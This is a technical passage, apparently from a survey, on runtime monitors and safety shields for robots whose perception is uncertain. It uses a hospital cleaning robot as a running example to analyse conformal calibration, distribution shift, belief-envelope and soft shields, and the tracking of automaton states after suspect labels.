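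The guarantee is also an average over all the calibration sets that the hospital might have collected. Feldman and colleagues note that with a fixed score and independent data, the true miss rate varies across these sets according to a beta distribution. With 99 faults and a threshold at the fourth-lowest score, it exceeds 5 per cent in about 26 per cent of calibration sets, and exceeds 8 per cent in about 4 per cent of them. A hospital that calibrates once and then runs the robot for a year would do better to use the second-lowest score, which reduces the chance of exceeding 5 per cent to about 4 per cent but causes more false alarms.

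Even when the average miss rate stays within its limit, misses can happen together. Luo and colleagues point out that this matters little to a driver who rarely faces a collision, but more to a company with a large fleet. They found little correlation between failures in two real driving datasets. Misses could be more correlated among ten hospital robots with the same detector and threshold if the cleaners change the floor polish overnight.

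### The taxiing test

Sinha and colleagues tested their calibrated monitor in X-Plane 11, a photorealistic flight simulator. The aircraft's perception network was trained on 40,000 labelled clear-morning images. The researchers trained an autoencoder on the same kind of images and used its reconstruction error as the monitor's score. They counted an estimate as a fault if it was off by more than 1.3 metres in distance from the centre line or 7 degrees in heading. The aircraft had to stay within 6 metres of the centre line, and it braked to a stop after an alarm.

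All runs started in clear weather. In a third of them, on average, the simulator introduced one of seven disturbances, including darkness, motion blur, rain and snow. The disturbance began after 13 to 19 seconds and built up over five seconds to a randomly chosen severity. The researchers used 100 runs for calibration and 900 for testing.

The share of missed faults stayed below the bound at every risk level. At a total risk level of 5 per cent, including the rounding term, the monitor halted almost no fault-free runs. At 10 per cent, the aircraft never left the runway, and over 80 per cent of the halted runs would otherwise have ended in failure.

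Only about 33 of the calibration runs would have had bad weather, so the number of recorded faults was probably not far above the minimum of 19. With 20 to 39 faults, the 5 per cent setting places the threshold at the lowest recorded fault score. Such a strict threshold could work because the reconstruction error separated bad weather from clear skies very well. A change from vinyl to stone may alter the images less and be harder to detect.

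### A building nobody has sampled

The aircraft's network had never trained on rain or snow, but the engineers chose the monitor's threshold using runs with the same mix of weather as the test. The experiment therefore supports the method in conditions that were missing from the network's training data but included in the runs used to set the threshold. It doesn't show how the method performs in conditions missing from both.

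To remove the TV term, Sinha and colleagues assume that the mix of environments stays fixed between calibration and deployment, and that the calibration runs use the same controller, with a supervisor who knows the truth and triggers the fallback exactly at the first fault. They say that nobody can bound the term tightly without further assumptions. The engineers can't estimate it from their existing data either, because it compares the recorded faults with faults in the new building, where nobody has recorded any. Unlabelled images from that building would show how the scores are distributed there, but not which scores belong to wrong labels.

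Suppose 30 per cent of the faults in a new building are wet floors without glare. The calibration set contains no such faults, and their scores look normal. The other faults are of the familiar kind. TV is then 0.3, and the bound rises from 5 to 35 per cent. If the monitor misses 5 per cent of the familiar faults and all of the new ones, its miss rate is 33.5 per cent. The bound is accurate here, but the engineers could calculate it only because the example gave the 30 per cent figure.

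Feldman and colleagues measured this effect with a simulated quadcopter that flew among pillars unknown to its controller. They calibrated monitors on 25 crashes each, with a permitted miss rate of 5 per cent, and varied how often flights started in each half of the room. When the calibration data included crashes from both halves, the miss rate stayed near 5 per cent for every mix of starting points tested. When the data came from only one half, the miss rate rose steeply as crashes in the other half became more common. Leaving a kind of failure out of the calibration data therefore did far more damage than a change in how often known kinds occurred.

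Their monitor is especially likely to miss new kinds of failure because it checks for similarity to past crashes. An unfamiliarity score might still catch a new kind of failure if it looks unusual.

### Trial runs, weights and moving thresholds

The most direct response is to sample the new building before relying on the monitor there. Sinha and colleagues present their method for this purpose, with a few trial runs before deployment in a setting known to differ from the training data. The number of faults needed doesn't depend on the size of the detector, so sampling can take far less data than retraining. Luo and colleagues also suggest collecting a new calibration set after a shift, and most of their experiments used only about 50 unsafe examples.

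In the hospital, a staff member would accompany the robot with a moisture meter and stop it at the first wrong label. If the detector misses one spill in five, 100 staged crossings would yield about 20 faults, just enough for a 5 per cent target. However, trials on summer mornings don't represent conditions on winter evenings. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026), which calibrates a monitor for a two-armed robot, warns that hardware wear, sensor drift and changes in operators' behaviour can also invalidate a threshold during long deployments. The hospital would therefore have to repeat the trials from time to time.

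Engineers can also prepare for changes they expect. *SAFECAST* (2026) describes a failure monitor for robots that act on camera images and written instructions. Its developers add runs with deliberately altered images or instructions to the monitor's training data, its calibration data or both. The added runs improved failure detection in simulation and on a real robot arm. The developers acknowledge that performance may still fall under changes they didn't prepare for, and that the method doesn't restore exchangeability under arbitrary shifts.

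Weighted conformal methods keep the old data but change how much each case counts. If evening images made up 10 per cent of the calibration data but make up 30 per cent of the new building's images, each evening case counts three times as much. This works if only the frequency of different images has changed and a given image still has the same chance of each true label. The old data has no images of polished stone to reweight. Wet floors without glare break the assumption about labels, because images that showed a dry floor at home now often show a wet one.

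*WATCH* (2025) adapts to mild changes in the inputs by reweighting the old data, and raises an alarm when a change is too large for reweighting to handle. It uses a martingale, which works like a running bet against the hypothesis that the new data still fit the reweighted old data. If the hypothesis is true, a fair bet has at most one chance in 100 of ever growing to 100 times its starting value, so an alarm set at that level has a false-alarm risk of at most 1 per cent over the entire deployment. This method is suited to detecting whether the building has changed, but detecting that familiar-looking images now have different true labels requires some true labels from the new building.

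*Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (2025) describes two further methods and tests monitors that predict collisions up to five steps ahead. Robust conformal prediction adds a margin for shift, but the designer must know an upper limit on the size of the shift. That limit must be smaller than the tolerated error rate, so a 5 per cent error rate allows only small shifts. Larger shifts also require more calibration data. The designer would already need to know a lot about stone floors to show that they fall within the limit.

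Adaptive conformal prediction works under any shift, but its guarantee is slightly weaker. It adjusts the threshold as outcomes become known. A simple version for a 5 per cent miss rate lowers the threshold by 0.095 after each missed fault and raises it by 0.005 after each caught one. These changes balance when the monitor catches 19 faults for each one it misses.

A collision predictor soon gets feedback on whether its forecast was right, but the hospital robot may never get confirmation that a floor was wet. Without a water sensor or an inspector to reveal the errors, this version would never adjust its threshold. Even with that feedback, the long-run average permits a run of early misses. If the threshold starts at 0.7 and every fault in the new building scores 0.3, this version misses five faults before it catches the sixth.

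### False alarms per hour

Limiting misses does not limit false alarms, which accumulate over a long run. At 10 frames a second, a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent per frame produces 36 false alarms an hour. The guarantee from Sinha and colleagues doesn't allow a return to normal operation in the same run after an alarm, so each false alarm could require a visit from staff.

If the frames were independent, only about one ten-minute delivery in 400 would finish without a false alarm. In practice, false alarms come in clusters. If each cluster lasts three seconds, the 36 alarms cause about one interruption an hour. The hospital therefore can't predict how often its robot will stop from the per-frame rate alone. Engineers should count interruptions per hour on recorded runs with correct labels. To show with 95 per cent confidence that needless stops happen less than once per eight-hour shift,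 they need about 24 hours of such runs without a false alarm.

Much recent work on robot failures calibrates alarm thresholds to limit false alarms. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) sets its thresholds using only successful runs, which limits the share of new successful runs that trigger an alarm. According to the paper, a similar guarantee for missed failures would need failure data, which the method does not assume is available. Using only successful runs makes calibration much easier, but a shield needs a limit on missed failures more than a limit on false alarms.

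A simple version for the hospital uses the highest score from each of 99 runs with correct labels. If the engineers set the threshold at the 95th-lowest of these scores, a new run with correct labels has at most a 5 per cent chance of exceeding it. At six deliveries an hour, a 5 per cent rate means one false interruption every three hours and 20 minutes on average.

The engineers can compare this threshold with the one from the recorded faults. If the false-alarm target requires a threshold of at least 0.55 and the miss target requires one of at most 0.62, any value in that range meets both. If the miss target required at most 0.42, no threshold would meet both, and the hospital would have to accept more interruptions or find a better score. Averaging the score over several frames may help, but the engineers must then recalibrate on the averaged scores, and brief spills may require a lower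 threshold.

Limits on false alarms also depend on exchangeability. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) calibrates on successful runs of known tasks and acknowledges that exchangeability holds only approximately for new ones. Its threshold varies with the time since the start of the run. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) uses a constant threshold because a shift in conditions can change a robot's speed, so that the same time step no longer corresponds to the same stage of the task. Its formal guarantee covers only successful runs in familiar conditions, and the support for other cases is experimental. A threshold calibrated in one building can therefore produce both too many false alarms and too many misses in an unfamiliar one.

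### Several propositions at once

The hospital's monitor has to catch both missed *wet* labels and false *dry* labels. Suppose the engineers rank 99 faults together by score, 96 of them missed *wet* labels and three false *dry* labels. If the three false *dry* labels have the lowest scores, a threshold at the fourth-lowest score would fail to catch any of them. The monitor could then miss nearly every future false *dry* label and still meet its overall 5 per cent target.

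A separate ranking for each kind of error prevents this. The method of Luo and colleagues builds on Mondrian conformal prediction, which divides the data into categories and gives a guarantee for each one. However, each category needs its own recorded faults, so ten propositions with one dangerous kind of error each would need at least 200 faults for a 5 per cent target.

The engineers should also count only errors that change the automaton's state. Otherwise, a harmless false *dry* in q0 could count as a run's first fault, and an alarm there would count as a success even if the monitor missed a dangerous error later.

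The targets don't have to be equal. If β_i is the share of deliveries with a fault of kind i and ε_i is the share of those that the monitor may miss, the total risk of a silent fault is at most

Σ_i β_i ε_i

Suppose that one delivery in 100 contains a missed spill and one in 1,000 contains a dangerous false *dry*. If the alarm misses 0.5 per cent of the first kind and 5 per cent of the second, each kind goes undetected in one delivery in 20,000, and together they reach the hospital's limit of one in 10,000. The rarer error requires 20 recorded faults and the more common one requires 200.

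False alarms can also add up across monitors. If ten monitors each raise false alarms on 0.1 per cent of frames and any one of them can stop the robot, up to 1 per cent of frames trigger a false alarm, or 360 an hour at 10 frames per second. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* instead requires two monitors to agree, one for unfamiliar observations and one for uncertainty about the next actions. This reduces false alarms but increases misses. If each monitor misses 5 per cent of faults, the pair can miss up to 10 per cent.

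Engineers can keep the 5 per cent limit by combining the scores before calibration. They convert both scores to a common scale, take the lower of the two at each step, and rank the values it takes at the first recorded faults. The limit then applies to the two scores together.

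## Letting the shield act on uncertain labels

An alarm threshold turns degrees of uncertainty into an on/off decision. If the hospital sets it at 0.55, the shield treats every label as certain when the score is 0.54, but at 0.56 the alarm stops the robot and calls a member of staff. A shield can also take the uncertainty as input, either as a set of situations the robot might be in or as a probability for each, and permit only the actions that are acceptable across them.

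Suppose the detector can't decide whether the robot has just driven through water or over a glossy dry patch. The shield permits the mat whether the wheels are wet or dry, but the airlock only if they are dry. The robot therefore goes to the mat and loses two moves, whereas an alarm would have kept it waiting for staff. (Carrying such a doubt through many steps takes more bookkeeping, because each automaton state depends on the labels before it.)

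Sometimes no action is acceptable across all the possibilities, so the permitted set is empty. An empty set can itself trigger the fallback.

### Prediction sets

Scarbro and colleagues apply conformal prediction to the labels instead of the alarm. Their detector outputs a set of possible answers, built with a standard recipe. In its simplest form, the recipe has three steps:

1. Run the detector on n labelled images that it did not train on. Score each image as 1 − p, where p is the probability that the detector gave to the true answer.
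2. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one in place (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Call it q.
3. In operation, put every answer with a probability of at least 1 − q into the set.

If the new image is exchangeable with the calibration images, the set contains the true answer with probability at least 1 − α. For example, a detector might give a floor a 0.04 probability of being wet. Ordinarily, it would report "not wet". But if q is 0.97, the set includes every answer with a probability of at least 0.03, so the shield must also allow for a wet floor.

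The conformal shield also needs an ordinary shield, computed as if perception were perfect. If Δ(s) is the set of actions that the ordinary shield permits in situation s, the conformal shield permits, for a prediction set C,

⋂ Δ(s) over all s in C

This requires no model of how a camera produces images or how a network reads them, which is the main attraction of the method.

The 1 − α coverage guarantee is an average over all images, so if spills are rare, the sets can meet it while omitting the "spill" label from every image that shows one. To prevent this, the hospital would have to calibrate separately on wet and dry floors, as it does for its alarm thresholds.

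The simple recipe can also produce an empty set. If the detector is so accurate that q is 0.05, only answers with a probability of at least 0.95 enter the set, so an image rated 0.6 wet and 0.4 dry gets none. Because the shield permits any action that is allowed under every answer in the set, an empty set would make it permit all actions on the images where the detector is least certain. The software should treat an empty set as complete uncertainty and include every answer.

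### The taxiing robot

Scarbro and colleagues tested their shield on a small simulated wheeled robot, which stood in for an aircraft following the centre line of a taxiway. They collected 5,500 camera images with the robot at random positions, and used 60 per cent to train the network, 10 per cent for validation, 15 per cent for calibration and 15 per cent for testing. The network assigns each image to one of 15 states, each combining one of five sideways positions with one of three headings.

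The robot moves forward at every step and chooses to go left, right or straight on. In the model, it carries out the chosen command 90 per cent of the time and one of the other two otherwise. It fails if it leaves the taxiway or turns too far, and it is stuck if the shield permits no action. It can easily get stuck, because a robot near the left edge that points left must turn right, and one near the right edge that points right must turn left. If a prediction set contains both states, no command is acceptable in both, so the shield permits none.

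The researchers used the network's measured errors to calculate how likely the robot was to fail or get stuck in runs of up to 30 steps. They compared the results with those for a shield that acted on the same network's single best guess instead of a prediction set. Prediction sets generally made failure less likely. With sets that should contain the truth 95 per cent of the time, the robot rarely got stuck and completed more runs than it did with single guesses. At 99 and 99.5 per cent, failures fell further, but the sets grew so large that the robot often got stuck and completed fewer runs.

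At the strictest setting, 99.5 per cent, q is the fourth-highest score among the 825 calibration images, so a few odd images largely determine how big the sets are.

### What the conformal shield guarantees

Scarbro and colleagues wanted to prove a local guarantee that whenever the shield permits an action, the risk of that action is at most λ, with a probability of at least 1 − α. Their definition of risk assumes that the robot perceives everything correctly from then on and acts as safely as possible, so even this guarantee would be optimistic.

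They leave the guarantee unproved because it requires the calibration images to be exchangeable with the images the shielded robot sees. The calibration images come from a robot moving at random without a shield, and a shielded robot visits places in different proportions. If it spends more time where the network is less accurate, its prediction sets will omit the true label more often than the guarantee allows. The researchers suggest calibrating, building the shield, running it in simulation to collect new images, and repeating the process. Whether this would establish the guarantee is an open question.

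Even with a local guarantee, the chance of at least one error would grow with the length of the run. If errors at different steps were independent, sets with 95 per cent coverage would omit the true state at least once in about 64 per cent of 20-step runs. With 99.5 per cent coverage, this would happen in about 10 per cent of such runs.

The proven bound for whole runs, 1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ, assumes perfect perception and is weak even then. The strictest λ in the taxiing study was 0.1, and for 30 steps this gives

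1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.96

A guarantee that the robot will fail in at most 96 per cent of runs is of little use. Lowering that bound to 5 per cent would require a λ of about 0.0017.

The bound can't be tightened in general, because Scarbro and colleagues describe a system that reaches it exactly, with a single action that fails with probability λ each time. The shield allows a new risk of λ at every step. Making it look further ahead doesn't change that, although it may help in a particular system.

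### Beliefs with error margins

A prediction set doesn't use earlier images or weight its members by probability, so an unlikely member can block an action just as a likely one can. Scarbro and Mangal's interval-belief shield uses both the history and the probabilities.

Testers first estimate the detector's error rates in each true situation. They show it wet floors and dry floors and count how often it gives each output. The Clopper–Pearson method, a standard way to calculate a confidence interval for a proportion, then gives a range for each rate. The hospital has two situations and two outputs, so there are four ranges. To have 95 per cent confidence that all four are right, testers allow each a 0.0125 probability of being wrong. If the detector misses none of 100 wet floors, the range for its miss rate is then 0 to about 5 per cent, narrowing to 0 to about 0.5 per cent if it misses none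 of 1,000.

Rates for each true situation do not depend on the robot's routes, which avoids the problem that prevented a proof for the conformal shield.

The shield also keeps a belief, which is a probability for each situation given everything the robot has done and every output it has received. After an action, the known model of the environment shifts the belief. After an output o, Bayes' rule updates it:

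b′(s) = b(s) Z(o | s) / Σ_r b(r) Z(o | r)

Here b(s) is the probability of situation s before the output, and Z(o | s) is the probability of output o in that situation. Since Z is known only within a range, many beliefs fit the same history. Tracking all of them exactly becomes unmanageable because the number of extreme cases grows exponentially with the number of steps.

Scarbro and Mangal therefore keep a simpler and larger collection, the belief envelope, defined by a lowest and a highest probability for each situation. After each step, they compute every new limit with a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that computers solve reliably. Bayes' rule contains a multiplication and a division that don't fit into a linear program, so Scarbro and Mangal replace the multiplication with linear limits that include every possible product, and remove the division by rescaling. These changes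 can make the envelope too large but never too small.

Finally, the shield permits an action a if

min over b in the envelope of Σ b(s), summed over the s in which a is acceptable, ≥ β

where β is the permission threshold. In words, even the least favourable belief must give the action a probability of at least β of being acceptable.

### A worked example

Scarbro and Mangal illustrate the calculation with two states that do not change. Let state 1 be a dry floor and state 2 a wet one, and suppose an action, such as driving at full speed, is safe only on a dry floor. So far, the probability that the floor is dry is between 0.4 and 0.6. The detector now reports "dry", which it does with a probability between 0.7 and 0.9 on a dry floor and between 0.2 and 0.4 on a wet one.

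The lowest new probability of a dry floor comes from the least favourable value in each range:

(0.4 × 0.7) / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) = 0.28 / 0.52 ≈ 0.538

The highest comes from the most favourable values:

(0.6 × 0.9) / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2) = 0.54 / 0.62 ≈ 0.871

The new envelope runs from 0.538 to 0.871. The shield blocks full speed at a permission threshold of 0.6, because the lower bound of 0.538 is too low, but permits it at a threshold of 0.5. A shield that used only the middle of each range would compute a single probability of 0.727 and permit full speed at either threshold.

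Another "dry" report would raise the lower limit to 0.671, and the shield would then permit full speed at 0.6 as well. After five such reports in a row, which take half a second at ten frames a second, the lower limit is 0.916.

However, the calculation counts each report as new evidence. Successive frames look alike, so five frames of the same floor provide little more evidence than one, but they raise the lower limit as fast as five independent reports would. The hospital should update the belief only when the robot's view has changed substantially, or measure the error rates on whole stretches of video instead of single frames.

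### What the extra caution achieves

Scarbro and Mangal prove that if all true error rates lie within their ranges, every permitted action is acceptable with probability at least β. If an acceptable action never leads out of the safe states, as in their test models, the robot stays safe for H steps with probability at least β^H. This bound falls as quickly as the conformal shield's as H grows. With a threshold β of 0.95, it guarantees only a 36 per cent chance of staying safe for 20 steps.

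The measured results were better than that. The main test used TaxiNet, a model of an aircraft following a runway, with error rates from a real perception network. The model has 16 states, including one for failure. A neural network trained without a shield chose the actions, and when the shield blocked one, a random permitted action replaced it. In the "uniform" test, each run drew its error rates at random from the learned ranges. The table gives results for 200 runs of 20 steps per condition. The single-belief shield updates one belief using the best estimate of each error rate, and the last shield in the table uses only the latest perception output.

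| Shield | Threshold | Failed | Stuck | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief envelope | 0.90 | 25.5% | 21.5% | 53% |
| Single belief | 0.95 | 35.5% | 15.5% | 49% |
| Single belief | 0.90 | 36% | 1% | 63% |
| Latest output only | 0.95 | 8.5% | 91.5% | 0% |

The first two rows compare each shield at its own lowest failure rate. The envelope prevented about ten failures in every 100 runs and caused six more runs to get stuck.

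The size of this advantage is uncertain. The envelope's 25.5 per cent failure rate came from the best of nine thresholds, and at the neighbouring thresholds of 0.85 and 0.95 it failed in 43.5 and 34 per cent of runs. This unevenness suggests luck played a part. A harder test, with error rates chosen within the ranges to cause as many failures as possible, gave a similar gap, with failure rates of 27 per cent for the envelope and 37.5 per cent for the single belief. But in a further test of this kind that varied the width of the ranges, the best results were 27 per cent for the envelope and 29.5 per cent for the single belief, which almost never got stuck.

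The envelope helps most when outputs are ambiguous. In a grid world with 50 states and only three possible outputs, it failed in 5.5 per cent of runs, compared with 16 per cent for the single belief, but it got stuck more often, in 80.5 per cent of runs compared with 52.5 per cent. In a pole-balancing task where each output nearly identifies the state, the simplest shield did about as well as the more elaborate ones that could run on that task.

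The envelope also needs far more computation. On TaxiNet, each decision took 83 milliseconds, compared with 9 microseconds for the single belief. A robot whose camera delivers ten frames a second could just keep up. In a task with 344 states, the calculation was infeasible. The hospital's map is small, but adding more floors and propositions would soon make it too large.

Scarbro and Mangal compared their shields with the conformal shield in a separate experiment, using perception data from the simulated taxiing robot. The next table gives each shield's lowest failure rate under uniform perception.

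| Shield | Setting | Failed | Stuck | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal | 99.5% sets | 12.5% | 85.5% | 2% |
| Belief envelope | threshold 0.90 | 32% | 46% | 22% |
| Single belief | threshold 0.95 | 47% | 15% | 38% |

These figures are not comparable with those in the earlier table because the perception data differ. The paper again reports 200 runs per condition, but the margins of error for the two belief shields are about as wide as 100 runs would produce. With 95 per cent sets, the conformal shield never got stuck but failed in 75 per cent of runs. At high confidence it got stuck in many runs, which the researchers attribute to its neglect of history and probabilities. None of the three settings they tried gave a useful balance between getting stuck and failing.

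### An empty permitted set as a trigger

Whether a stuck run ends in success or failure depends on what takes over. Scarbro and colleagues mention several possible responses, such as taking another reading, halting or alerting an operator, but they don't study any of them. The choice of response can change which shield is safer. On TaxiNet, failures and stuck runs add up to 47 per cent for the envelope and 37 per cent for the single belief at a threshold of 0.90, so the single belief would be safer if the fallback never worked. With a fallback that always worked, only the failures would remain, and the envelope would be safer, with 25.5 per cent against 36. The two shields would be equally safe if the fallback rescued about half of the stuck runs.

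The trigger works only if the shield applies an absolute safety standard to each action. Many earlier shields compare each action with the safest one available and block those that are much riskier. According to Scarbro and colleagues, such a shield gives no overall guarantee, because even the safest action may be entirely unsafe. Its permitted set is also never empty, so it never triggers the fallback.

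An absolute standard can instead leave the shield with no action to allow. The same researchers construct an example in which a shielded robot is almost certain to get stuck even with perfect perception, so an empty set of allowed actions may result from the layout of the environment rather than doubtful labels. Engineers can tell the two causes apart by running the shield in simulation with correct labels and recording where the robot still gets stuck.

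When to treat the permitted set as empty depends on the available actions. The taxiing robot can't stand still, so its permitted set can actually become empty. The hospital robot can always wait at the junction, so its permitted set there always contains at least that action. But a robot that can only wait is as stuck as one with no permitted actions, so the hospital robot should switch to the fallback when waiting is the only option left.

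Uncertainty can also arise after the robot has committed to an action. A conformal shield evaluates each image separately, so it might open the airlock after one confidently labelled image and become uncertain only once the robot is inside, where it can't stop. The permitted set is then empty. A shield that keeps a belief is less prone to this because one image rarely outweighs all the earlier ones, but strong contrary evidence can still arrive too late.

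### Soft shields

Yang, Marra and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields*, use uncertain labels without a permission threshold. Their shield makes risky actions less likely instead of forbidding them. If π(a) is the probability that the agent would choose action a, the shield changes it to

π⁺(a) = π(a) P(safe | a) / Σ_c π(c) P(safe | c)

The safety probabilities come from a short program that combines the detector's outputs with rules. In one example, the detector gives a probability of 0.8 that there is an obstacle in front of a car, and a rule sets the probability of a crash at 0.9 if the car accelerates towards an obstacle. The probability that accelerating is safe is then 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.28. The designer has to write only the rules that concern safety, not a full model of the environment.

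By the program's own estimate, the new policy is never less safe than the old one. The improvement can be small, though. Suppose the hospital robot would choose the airlock with a probability of 0.9 and the mat with 0.1, and there is an even chance that its wheels are wet. The new probability of choosing the airlock is

(0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1) ≈ 0.82

The risk of carrying water into the ward falls only from 45 to 41 per cent. A threshold shield would have blocked the airlock.

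Yang and colleagues reduce this problem by training the agent through the shield and penalising unsafe policies, so that it learns to prefer safer actions. They tested the method in two grid games and a car race, using detectors that were more than 99 per cent accurate. Their agent broke the safety rule 24.5 per cent less often than one with a conventional shield, which has to round each probability to 0 or 1, and they conclude that this rounding is harmful.

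The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it looks. The soft shield still had a 25.7 per cent advantage with perfect sensors, when there was nothing to round, so most of the gain probably came from the training method. In the car race with perfect sensors, the conventional shield caused 18 per cent more violations than no shield, because the sensors didn't capture the car's momentum.

The basic version also looks only one step ahead, which is not far enough for the hospital's airlock. In one of the grid games, looking two steps ahead instead of one cut violations by about a fifth, and looking three steps ahead cut them further. But computation time rises steeply, from 0.01 seconds per evaluation for one step to 0.66 seconds for three and 27 seconds for four.

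A soft shield has no built-in trigger for a fallback. If all actions are equally dangerous, the formula leaves the agent's choice unchanged. A designer could add a trigger by switching to the fallback when Σ_c π⁺(c) P(safe | c), the estimated safety of the new policy, drops below a chosen level. For a hospital with strict limits on contamination, the soft shield seems better suited to training the agent than to enforcing those limits on the ward.

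### When error rates leave their ranges

All three shields rely on the detector's probabilities or error rates being accurate. The soft shield uses the probabilities without correcting them, so it treats a wet stone floor as safe if the detector is nearly certain the floor is dry. The conformal shield can correct for overconfidence only if it also appears in the calibration images, which rules out overconfidence that appears only in a new building.

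The interval-belief shield's guarantee holds only under the explicit assumption that every true error rate lies within its learned range. The ranges allow for the limited number of test images, but they cover a new building only if its error rates happen to fall inside them. The rates stayed within the ranges in all of Scarbro and Mangal's tests, including the harder ones, so the tests don't measure what happens when rates fall outside. A calculation for the hospital shows what could go wrong in that case.

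Suppose that one trip in 20 crosses a spill, that the detector at home misses at most 0.5 per cent of wet floors, and that it reports at most 5 per cent of dry floors as wet. After a report of "not wet", the shield calculates that the floor is wet with a probability of at most

(0.05 × 0.005) / (0.05 × 0.005 + 0.95 × 0.95) ≈ 0.0003

or about one in 3,600. In the building with polished stone, the detector misses 20 per cent of wet floors. The same report then leaves a probability of about 0.011, or one in 91. The shield still calculates one in 3,600, because nothing has told it that the rate has changed. With a permission threshold of 0.999, it opens the airlock when it should have kept it closed.

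Missed spills make the shield restrict the robot less often, so the permitted set does not become empty in this case. An operator who watched only the number of stuck runs or detours would see a slight improvement. If the new floor had made the labels flicker between *wet* and *dry*, the belief would have stayed uncertain and the robot would have got stuck more often, which would at least have drawn attention to the problem.

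Counting the detector's reports over many trips doesn't reliably show whether its labels can still be trusted either. About 5 per cent of trips at home would produce a correct *wet* report, compared with 4 per cent on stone. Telling these rates apart would take more than a thousand trips, and the lower rate might be due to fewer spills in the new building.

If the designer widened the range for missed spills to include 20 per cent, then after every "not wet" report, even in the home building, the shield would have to allow for a probability of up to 0.011 that the floor was wet. With a threshold of 0.999, it would send the robot over the mat on every trip.

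With a monitor, the shield can use both ranges. While the images look like those from the home hospital, the shield uses the narrow range and the robot works at normal speed. When the monitor raises an alarm, the shield switches to the wide range, and the robot takes the mat every time until staff have measured the error rates on the new floor. This is less drastic than stopping the robot, but it works only if the wide range includes the new error rate, which it would not if the stone floor made the detector miss half of all spills. If the monitor fails to detect the change to stone, the shield keeps using the narrow range and the airlock stays open.

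## Keeping track of the automaton when past labels are in doubt

Even if the monitor detects the stone floor, its alarm can come too late. Suppose the detector missed a spill ten steps before the alarm, so the automaton stayed in q0 when it should have moved to q1. If the detector then labelled a plain stretch of corridor correctly, the automaton would still be in q0 at the alarm, because the correct label there is the empty one, which leaves the state unchanged. The shield would therefore still open the airlock.

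Only a correct *wet* or *dry* label removes the error, because *wet* leads to q1 and *dry* leads to q0 from either state. The robot may get neither label between the spill and the ward. After an alarm, the shield therefore has to stop relying on new labels and also correct the state it computed from old ones.

### Which labels become suspect

Let T be the first step under the new conditions and τ the step at which the alarm sounds. The detection delay is τ − T, and the labels from T through τ are suspect. With the CUSUM figures used earlier, each frame of stone adds 0.2 to a running total, and the alarm sounds when the total reaches 2. If the stone begins at frame 101, the alarm sounds at frame 110, so the delay is nine frames and ten labels are suspect.

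The robot has a record of the alarm time τ but not of the change time T. A quick estimate of T is the first frame after the running total was last at zero, but random variation in the scores can make it too late. *Post-detection inference for sequential changepoint localization* (Saha and Ramdas, 2025) gives a more careful method that works with any alarm. It tests each step up to τ as a possible starting point and keeps the steps that fit the data. If the alarm came after the change, these steps include T with a chosen probability, such as 95 per cent. The hospital would then doubt every label from the earliest of these steps onwards.

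The guarantee does not cover false alarms, since the change may not have happened yet. This matters little for the robot, because a false alarm only makes it treat labels as unreliable when they were as accurate as usual. A bigger problem is that the general version of the method assumes independent observations, but successive frames look alike. The hospital should therefore add a margin and keep a log of labels and automaton states that goes back further than the longest delay seen in testing. The log may need to be long, because some monitors in the LunarLander tests took hundreds of steps to raise an alarm.

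A limit on the alarm's delay is also useful before any alarm sounds. *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation* (2023) describes shields that stay safe when their input arrives late, and *Configuration Monitor Synthesis* (2024) describes monitors that tolerate up to B lost observations in a row. The hospital could plan for a late alarm in a similar way. If the alarm always sounds within ten frames, the robot can wait at the junction for a second before it enters the airlock. An alarm about the corridor would then sound while the robot can still turn towards the mat.

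### Tracking every possible state

Runtime verification checks a running system against a rule, often using incomplete records. *Optimal Runtime Verification of Finite State Properties over Lossy Event Streams* (Kushwaha, Purandare and Dwyer, 2020) tracks every automaton state that the missing events could have led to. One of its rules is that a program must not change a list while still going through it. If the record shows "start, two unknown events, change, next item", the program broke the rule whatever the unknown events were.

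The hospital can do the same with suspect labels:

1. Take from the log the automaton state just before the first suspect label, and put it alone in a set S.
2. For the next step, list the labels that may be true. For a suspect label, these are all the values that the map allows at that place. For a label from a reliable source, the list has one entry.
3. Replace S with { δ(q, ℓ) : q ∈ S, ℓ in the list }.
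4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 up to the present, and then for every new step.

Suppose a spill may lie on either of two stretches of the corridor, the camera's detector reports nothing on either, and the alarm sounds at the junction. The robot's position is known, so *ward* is not in doubt, and the mat has its own moisture sensor.

| Step | Place and report | Labels that may be true | State if the robot trusts the camera | Possible states |
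|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Start of corridor | none | q0 | q0 |
| 1 | First stretch, camera reports nothing | none, *wet* | q0 | q0, q1 |
| 2 | Second stretch, camera reports nothing | none, *wet* | q0 | q0, q1 |
| 3 | Junction, alarm | none | q0 | q0, q1 |
| 4 | Mat, its sensor reports *dry* | *dry* | q0 | q0 |

The set grows at step 1 and shrinks only at step 4. The label at step 3 is certain but empty, so both states remain possible. A report of *dry* from the camera would not have shrunk the set either, because that report is suspect. A reliable report of *wet* would have shrunk it to q1.

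As with a prediction set, the shield permits an action only if it is acceptable in every possible state. At the junction, it therefore permits the mat and rules out the airlock. The shield doesn't need the probability of each state. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) proves that in tasks where an agent must reach a target and avoid bad states, whether it can still do so with certainty depends only on which states are possible.

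If the robot had entered the ward after step 3, the possible states would have been q0 and the bad state. In runtime verification, the verdict for such cases is "unknown". *Towards the Combination of Model Checking and Runtime Verification on Multi-Agent Systems* (2022) defines a monitor that returns "true" if every continuation of the run satisfies the rule, "false" if every continuation breaks it, and "unknown" otherwise. The monitor never returns "true" for the hospital rule, because the robot may always cross another spill. When labels are in doubt, "unknown" also covers runs in which the robot may already have broken the rule.

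Kushwaha and colleagues want no false reports of violations, so they return "false" only when the bad state is the only possible state left. A shield has to do the opposite and block an action if it would be dangerous in any possible state.

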